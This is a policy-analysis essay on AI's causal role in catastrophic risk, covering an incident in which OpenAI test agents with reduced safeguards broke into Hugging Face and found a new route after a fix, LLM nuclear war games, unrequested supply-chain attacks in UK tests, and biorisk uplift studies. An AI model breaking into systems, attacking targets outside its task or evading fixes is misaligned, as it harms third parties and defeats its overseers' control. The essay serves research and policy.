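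Engadget concluded in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* that the incident was "caused by a failure of safeguards". OpenAI described it as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Both descriptions are right because, in Mackie's terms, the agents' behaviour and the missing safeguards were parts of the same sufficient condition. Sienicki and Sienicki list misaligned AI and organisational failure as separate ways a catastrophe could begin, but they allow that the two can interact, as happened here.

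The intrusion was far from an existential catastrophe, but it shows that AI can already be the primary cause of a serious incident, at least in a test with reduced safeguards. For a similar incident to be existential, it would have to do much more harm, and people would have to be unable to stop it in time.

### Where to act

If a catastrophe requires several conditions, removing any one of them is enough to prevent it, and the primary cause may not be the best one to remove. Phenylketonuria is a genetic disease, but doctors treat it mainly by changing the patient's diet. To prevent a nuclear launch after an AI false alarm, governments could improve the warning software (the AI), take missiles off high alert (the hazard), or give commanders more time and a reliable way to contact the other side (the vulnerability).

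The label matters more when we ask whether a defence will last. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different way to send messages through it. A fake video, by contrast, does not change when officials install a hotline. If AI selects the harmful steps, closing one route may lead it to another, so governments and companies have a stronger reason to act on the AI itself. Human attackers adapt too, which is a reason to control dangerous materials as well as chatbots. We cannot tell from one incident how persistent other agents would be, but it supports the caution of Sienicki and Sienicki. They say that blocking one pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but that this does not show the overall risk has fallen until someone has examined the alternatives.

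Kasirzadeh matches policy to the type of cause. For a sudden takeover, she wants central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For harms that accumulate, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data about emerging patterns. She would combine both in a two-tier system.

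The Federation's briefing, linked to its joint project with the Future of Life Institute, instead sorts policies by whether they reduce the threat, the vulnerability, the consequences or the uncertainty about all three. It asks governments to build up their own technical expertise first, and then makes six recommendations:

- test AI systems under realistic conditions
- track early signs of new capabilities and tie them to decisions
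- apply stricter rules to the most capable systems
- regulate how organisations use AI, including who can intervene
- speed up defensive uses of AI
- prepare for failures with backup systems and crisis plans.

Both proposals call for more oversight of the most capable systems and earlier warning of trouble. Kasirzadeh is more ambitious about international control, but her network of monitors has to recognise thresholds that nobody yet knows how to measure. The Federation's proposal does more to prepare for the period after something goes wrong. Backup power in a hospital helps whether AI, a storm or a careless engineer caused the blackout, so governments can start on it before anyone agrees about AI's causal role. But the briefing does not rank its six recommendations or estimate their costs, so a government that can afford only two has little guidance on which to choose.

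The July intrusion happened inside a company while it was testing a model it never meant to release. A regulator watching banks or hospitals would not have seen the warning signs. Kasirzadeh's central tier and the Federation's proposals for incident reporting and controls on highly capable systems seem better suited to such a case.

### Who is responsible

A developer can be guilty of serious wrongdoing even if its AI is only a contributing cause of harm. If a manufacturer knowingly sells a car with faulty brakes and a drunk driver kills someone because the brakes fail, the driver's guilt does not clear the manufacturer. Likewise, an attacker's guilt does not by itself clear the company whose AI helped. The company would have a worse excuse if it said that a rival's chatbot would have given the same help, because every company could say this, and none would then be responsible for help that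 only AI could have provided.

Responsibility depends instead on what someone knew, what they could control and how hard it would have been to prevent the harm. This can favour developers, since it would be unfair to blame them for every phishing email that looked like marketing, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example. OpenAI's position in July was very different because it ran the agents, had reduced the safeguards and had received warnings. It has accepted that the incident "should never have occurred".

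Calling AI the primary cause could have the opposite effect and let everyone else escape blame. People directed the test, although "no human directed" the attack. A commander who says that the system recommended a strike still approved it, and the government that bought the system may have left him too little time to question the recommendation. Blaming the AI system alone would also leave victims with nobody to hold to account, because the system cannot compensate them.

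Governments decide how much anyone finds out about such incidents. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, US congressman Suhas Subramanyam said he could not know whether the intrusion was unprecedented, because reporting was still voluntary. He wants to make reporting mandatory. METR already had evidence of a wider pattern, having documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against their users' intentions at the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

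METR's own investigation shows why access matters. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing beyond what it had noted. METR also admitted that it had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It now wants outside experts to be allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data. That would help establish whether an agent's behaviour stemmed from its developer's training, and so how much responsibility the developer bears.

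## AI and the chance of nuclear war

AI does not need control of any missiles to make nuclear war more likely. It could make crises between nuclear-armed states more frequent, or make each crisis more likely to end in a launch. As long as crises are rare, the chance of nuclear war in a given year is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{nuclear war}) \approx (\text{expected number of crises}) \times \Pr(\text{launch} \mid \text{crisis})$$

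If a crisis occurs every five years and each has a 2% chance of leading to a nuclear launch, the chance of a launch is 0.4% a year. If AI made crises 50% more frequent and each one 50% more likely to lead to a launch, the chance would be 0.9% a year. These figures are only illustrative. Whether a nuclear war would become an existential catastrophe depends on nuclear winter and on how survivors cope.

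### Less time to decide

A missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. In that time, officers have to detect the launch, check that it is real and reach the president. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, needed a few minutes to think before he correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He reasoned partly that a real attack would hardly have begun with only five missiles.

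AI is already speeding up conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which the American military uses to find targets. With Maven, twenty people in one army corps did the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes instead of hours or days, and their forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

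Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war is not direct evidence about nuclear escalation. But a nuclear-armed state might conclude from it that an enemy could destroy its missiles and command posts before its leaders understood what was happening. It could then prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, or allow junior commanders to fire if they lost contact with the capital. Either precaution would make a surprise attack less attractive but a mistaken launch more likely.

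AI could cause the same fear by helping to find weapons that a state relies on hiding, such as mobile launchers and submarines. Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has an independent 50% chance of locating each one at the right moment. The enemy would find all four about 6% of the time. If the chance for each submarine rose to 80%, it would find all four about 41% of the time. A first strike would still be reckless, since one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. But the chances are probably not independent, because a method that finds one submarine may well find the others. A government might also put its other missiles on higher alert long before it was sure its submarines were exposed.

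AI could also become part of nuclear command and control, the network of sensors, people and communications through which a government detects an attack and gives orders. The most obvious danger is letting software decide whether to launch. That is probably easier to prevent than using AI to interpret radar signals or summarise intelligence, which looks like routine modernisation. If an AI-generated summary wrongly described a military exercise as preparations to attack, the president would still decide whether to launch, but based on false information. The Federation of American Scientists includes these "nuclear-adjacent" systems among the high-risk uses that need independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with them.

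### Whether people trust machines too much

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

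*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. In it, 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds per picture to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from details such as the shape of the tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

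People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. After AI advice, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, versus 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. But their measure counts every change of answer, including those where the AI was right, so it only indirectly shows how much people relied on AI by mistake.

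Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and counted mistakes separately. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, against 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

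This is encouraging because future officers made fewer than half as many of these mistakes. Training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the other group, although the statistical model adjusts for this. They were no better at accepting good advice, which both groups failed to follow in about 45% of trials. Students identifying aircraft for a little course credit are also in a very different position from a general who has just been told that missiles are coming.

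More accurate machines may not solve the problem. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Nuclear warning may be an especially bad case, because an officer could work with a system for years without seeing it fail. An army's procedures can also cause these errors. If they require officers to accept the algorithm's output, even a well-trained officer will pass on its mistakes.

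### Language models in simulated crises

If commanders tend to follow AI advice, it matters what the AI would advise. Researchers have studied this by having language models play leaders in fictional crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which a single model played eight nations over 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

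None of the five models showed a statistically significant fall in escalation in any scenario. Even in the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare. They made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them. The exception was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. Its output once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for a nuclear strike, and such strikes made up about 7% of its actions.

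All these models are now obsolete, and the experiment had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with human players in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, then had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same situation. In the first of two moves, the teams advised the president on how to respond and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The second move took place after the weapon had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia.

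The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. *Human vs. Machine* therefore supports the claim that models can be more aggressive than experts, though not that they always are.

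Some of the failures are reasons to be wary of a model's advice. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. This may be because the president had ranked the safety of American troops above avoiding escalation. Whether the simulated advisers were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and their discussions had little of the disagreement expected of real advisers.

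*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Neither could see the other's choice until it had made its own. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

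At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. Threats of a strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76% of the games. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Models de-escalated only by reducing their level of violence.

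GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. In games without one, its highest level of escalation was typically 175 on a scale where 450 marked the first real use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out war. With a deadline, it was typically 900. The model lost all its games against other models without a deadline and won 75% with one. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have made it look far more cautious than it was. But only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change, and some of the comparisons rest on two or three games.

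Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, and a rule simulating accidents raised that to the maximum. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that these accidents could only escalate the conflict and began only once a player had reached the nuclear part of the scale. A real accident, such as a broken radio link, could also stop an attack. Payne's rule therefore largely caused these two wars, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme steps before the rule applied.

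### Why the games do not give a probability of war

Payne did not measure how likely AI is to start a nuclear war, although headlines such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) could give that impression. Three all-out wars in 21 games do not imply a probability of one in seven.

Each game started in a crisis, so the games don't measure how often crises happen. The models also made every decision, whereas a real leader would have other advisers and could ignore the software. To estimate the probability of war from Payne's results, we would need to know how often leaders will consult such models in a crisis, how often they will follow the advice, and whether the models would give the same advice to a real government. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these.

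The models' behavior in the games also doesn't match history. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite the Cuban missile crisis and other confrontations between nuclear powers. That record would be almost impossible to explain if human leaders behaved like Payne's models. Luck can hardly account for so large a difference, though Payne notes that it may have played a part.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object more generally that war games are a way to study human judgement, and a game between language models provides data only about language models. They suspect that the models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use their weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept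 defeat. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

Their objection is right about crises run by people, but it becomes somewhat weaker as people begin to rely on models, because the models' tendencies could then affect what people do. The experiments are best read as a safety test. They give governments a good reason not to let these models advise on escalation without much more testing. Payne says that nobody proposes to let them make nuclear decisions. Comparing his results with those of 2024 also cannot show that models have become more warlike, since his games began in a nuclear crisis while one of Rivera and colleagues' scenarios began in peace.

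### Fake media in wartime

A fake video could push a crisis towards war if officials believed it, or if it made the public so angry that leaders found it hard to back down. Even a crude text written without AI has provoked a nuclear-armed government. In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister read an invented news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear attack, and he replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, though nothing came of it.

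In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, traced an altered video in which a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The video received around 700,000 views on X, and Indian news organisations repeated the claim. During the war between Israel and Iran the following month, BBC Verify found that the three most viewed fake videos it had examined had more than 100 million views in total.

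AI-made fakes now appear quickly in wars and reach very large audiences, including in the conflict between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers. No public evidence shows that such a fake has changed a decision about nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to stop fighting within days, and their governments had their own radar and intelligence reports. Old footage and video game clips also spread widely during the fighting, so it is unclear how much AI added.

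Convincing fakes could also lead officials to dismiss a genuine message, such as a president's recorded statement that a missile launch was an accident.

### Cyber-attacks that nobody ordered

Armed forces often use the same satellites and communications networks for conventional and nuclear operations. If a government finds an intruder in such a network, it may not be able to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable its nuclear forces. It may also be wrong about who is responsible. In peacetime it could investigate for months, but in a crisis it might assume the worst and act before it lost control of its weapons.

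AI could make such intrusions more common, and recent tests suggest that it could cause them without any government's involvement. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that models were improving rapidly at hacking tasks. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) described the institute's test of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which spreads by corrupting software that other people install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the model's task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

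These figures do not measure how often the released model would do this, because OpenAI's safeguards are meant to prevent it. But safeguards can fail, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company's systems in July.

An AI agent could start an incident between two governments that had no quarrel, or damage a warning system, which might then raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. These possibilities weaken Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's 2022 claim that cybersecurity affects existential risk only through relations between states. Their claim still describes the last step before nuclear war fairly well, because a government has to decide to launch, and it is much more likely to see a strange intrusion as an attack if it already distrusts its rival.

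### Fear of falling behind

The race to develop AI could become a reason for war. A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight before that happens. Suppose it expects to get half of what is in dispute if it fights now, but only a fifth if it waits until its rival has better AI. If the damage it suffers in the war is equivalent to losing a fifth of what is in dispute, fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, more than the 0.2 it can expect from waiting.

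Nuclear-armed states normally avoid war with each other because a nuclear war would be far worse than losing almost any dispute. That could change if leaders believed that a rival's AI would soon make their own nuclear weapons useless, for instance by finding all their submarines. They might also attack a data centre, believing that the conflict would stay small. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could deter any state from trying to dominate the world through AI. But sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent, especially if the victim mistook it for the beginning of a larger attack.

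In every scenario in Payne's games where one power was rising and the other declining, the models argued for acting before it was too late. This may not show that fear of falling behind leads to war, because the instructions had told the models that the opportunity might not come again, and they may only have been repeating that. What governments say to each other and how they prepare would be better evidence. The United States and China both treat AI as a matter of national power, but that is far from planning a war over it.

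This is perhaps the most uncertain of the routes to nuclear war, because it depends on what leaders believe about future AI.

### How AI could lower the risk

AI could also prevent mistakes. A system that compared satellite, radar and seismic data might recognise a false alarm sooner and give a leader extra minutes to think. Whether this made a mistaken launch less likely would depend on how people responded. The expected number of mistaken launches per year is

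$$\text{mistaken launches} = (\text{false alarms per year}) \times \Pr(\text{commander acts on a false alarm})$$

If AI cut false alarms to a tenth and commanders stayed equally sceptical, the danger from false alarms would also fall to a tenth. If commanders became ten times as likely to believe each alarm, the benefit would disappear. Research on automation bias gives some reason to expect that they would trust a more accurate system more, but nothing in it suggests a tenfold increase, so better warning would probably reduce the danger overall.

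AI could also help states check that others are keeping an arms control agreement, for example by searching satellite images for new missile silos. But software that can count mobile launchers for inspectors may also help an attacker find them. Silos are much safer to monitor because states already know where most of them are.

The most important political step so far came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending this to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make the same promise separately if a joint statement is too difficult. It also recommends talks about how each state uses AI in its armed forces. These talks may be more valuable than the promise, because few governments seem to want software to launch their missiles,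 and the 2024 statement does not cover AI that interprets warnings or recommends a response.

A broader declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, partly addresses this gap. It says states should train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. The West Point results suggest such training could work, but the declaration is not binding.

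In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries were due to hold their next exchange by November. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese military network, the United States could use the channel to explain what had happened before China treated it as an attack. This would work only if the company noticed quickly and told its government, and if China believed the explanation. OpenAI's delay in recognising its own agents' break-in in July would have been far too long in a nuclear crisis.

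### What would show that AI had changed the risk

The absence of a nuclear war will be only weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk of one. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year without AI and 1% with it. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would be about 95% in the first case and 90% in the second, even though AI had doubled the annual risk.

Near misses would be more informative because there are more of them. If governments recorded every serious false alarm, they could see whether the number fell after they introduced AI, and whether officers rejected each one faster or more slowly. Fewer false alarms, rejected as quickly as before, would be good evidence that AI had made this part of the system safer. More alarms reaching national leaders, or officers no longer checking alarms against a second source, would suggest the opposite.

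Researchers could test the effect of AI advice more directly by giving experienced officers the same simulated crisis, letting half of them use an AI adviser, and making the adviser wrong in some of the games. This would combine the strengths of the existing studies, since Lamparth and colleagues studied experts but did not give them an AI adviser, while Kahn and colleagues gave people AI advice on a much simpler task. The experiment could show whether AI made people more likely to escalate, and by how much, though it would not give a probability of war.

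If a country put its missiles on higher alert or authorized local commanders to launch them, and its officials cited a rival's progress in AI as the reason, that would be a fairly clear sign of increased danger. Giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch, or agreeing to keep missiles off alert, would suggest less danger. Outsiders can see some of these changes from satellite images and official statements, but records of false alarms are mostly secret. Governments could let independent researchers with security clearances study these records and publish the trend without the details.

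## AI and the chance of an engineered pandemic

An engineered pandemic is the hazard for which we have the most direct estimates of AI's contribution. Much of what an attacker would have to do is ordinary laboratory work, so researchers can give volunteers a harmless version of it, let some of them use AI, and count how many succeed. They can't run a similar experiment to test whether AI advisers make nuclear war more likely. Forecasters have also estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic with and without particular AI capabilities. At first sight the estimates disagree, because experts forecast a fivefold rise in risk, while volunteers with AI did no better than those without it.

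### What the experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it for scenarios in which language models had reached certain capabilities, or in which governments and companies had adopted safeguards.

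| Scenario | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers about AI's capabilities. The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team on this test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

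The current risk is not necessarily 1.5% a year. The experts were estimating the risk in a world where AI had progressed much faster than they expected, and such a world would probably have even better models by 2028. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the risk they would expect from those later models. The answers also don't fit together well, because the median forecast is slightly lower if half of all non-experts could make influenza than if a model did well on a test, although the former would surely be more dangerous.

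A second survey gives another reason for doubt. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The institute began this project in August 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists. If the first group had been right about what that meant, the second group's median forecast should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, even though the question also covered outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion in damage. The second group disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 0.005% to 1%.

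### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 randomly chosen participants could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

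Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though even this difference was not quite statistically significant. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of a task, including on tasks they did not finish.

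Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. The model gives about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

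Part of the problem was that participants did not use the models as effectively as they could have. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### How both results can stand

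The trial studied novices who used mid-2025 models for a few laboratory tasks. The experts were asked about the whole world in 2028, which includes trained biologists and later models. Trained people may gain more from AI because they are better at recognising a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* offers weak evidence of this. In its early written test with 100 people, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of biologists with doctorates by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

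The trial also had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

But the trial does undermine one part of the forecast, because test scores seem to predict practical help less well than the experts assumed. The experts had associated matching the top virologists with a fivefold rise in risk. The AI group could use o3, which had already reached that level, yet o3 and its contemporaries gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

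Participants in the second survey had made a similar mistake. Before the trial's results were known, their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the results, 26 people lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast among those who answered both times fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

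Parry and colleagues also asked what results from a future trial would cause alarm. If a quarter of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. By these forecasts, even a very large improvement among novices would not raise the risk to 1.5%. The 1.5% figure was probably too high for the models of mid-2025, but the trial cannot show whether it is too high for 2028.

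### Newer models

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with models from 2026. The nearest thing is a new analysis of the old trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It examines participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. Before starting laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

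In the AI group, only 29 people attempted the task with the right pieces and a workable method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original data had suggested that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials chose correctly, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, wrong advice could account for much of the failure. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, who worked on the analysis for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written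 questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect.

In Zhang and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an average of 22% for leading experts. Recent models scored between 55% and 61% without human help, so the novices got only part of what the models could offer.

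Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, provides some evidence about experts. In a written exercise with 33 biologists, those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

The participants in the second survey expect progress in the laboratory to be slow. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures could be too low, because AI has reached high test scores much sooner than most forecasters expected. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors proposes a new trial every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

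### What the developers say

The companies have to judge their models before such a trial can finish. Anthropic uses two thresholds for help with making chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company says Opus 5.5 still has several of the weaknesses that kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, and that these limit how far it can replace scarce human expertise.

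In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would enable a beginner to make a weapon. They were right to act before they had proof. But because a model can reach a threshold such as CB-1 without anyone having shown that it would enable this, a company's announcement that a model has reached one does not measure uplift.

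The judgement about CB-2 may matter more, because a new pathogen could evade existing vaccines and tests. That judgement is also becoming harder to make. In June, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but that this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

All of these are self-assessments by a company that wants to sell the model. Anthropic also sets the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) updates its threshold for new weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that most of the evaluations require a lot of human work, and as far as its reviewers know, the company last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May. This makes the assessment hard for outsiders to repeat.

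Anthropic has nevertheless disclosed an embarrassing failure. Its filters for biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. About 50,000 people had access, and together with Anthropic's staff they had almost 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic later checked these and found no clearly malicious use, only a handful of conversations that might have had both good and bad purposes. It still raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because it now thinks other such failures are more likely to exist.

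### Materials, skill and motive

Sceptics argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that harm also requires someone to make a pathogen and release it. The sceptics' point applies to the trial, which gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain these without being noticed, so the trial's success rates are weak evidence of how many attackers would succeed.

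The argument is stronger evidence that the danger is small than that AI does not add to it. As with controls on dangerous materials, the later obstacles may stop the same share of attackers as before, but more will get through if AI gives more people a workable plan.

The added risk may be modest, because people who get their plan from AI are probably less capable in the laboratory than those who found one without it. But a lack of practical skill hinders some tasks more than others. More than half of the trial's internet group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. Very few people in either group finished the whole sequence.

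Another obstacle is that people who want to kill large numbers of others rarely have the necessary expertise and resources, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came unusually close to having all three. It had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and it used nerve gas in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground, which killed 13 people. AI could matter most for a group like this, which already has the intention and some of the means. The armed group Boko Haram has used several companies' chatbots, including for work on explosives, according to University of Cambridge research described in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

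### Defences

The last row of the forecast table is the most encouraging, because safeguards remove nearly all of the added risk and bring the forecast down to 0.4%. These safeguards include protection against users who trick a model into ignoring its rules, and a law requiring companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and each order. However, the Forecasting Research Institute also assumed that the most advanced models would all be closed, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections. Openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the 0.4% forecast assumes safer conditions than exist today.

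Screening DNA orders would still help against an attacker with an open model. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* listed a *Science* report that the United States had imposed new rules on such orders, and that biosecurity experts had given them "tempered praise". The rules will help less if an attacker can order from a company in a country without such rules.

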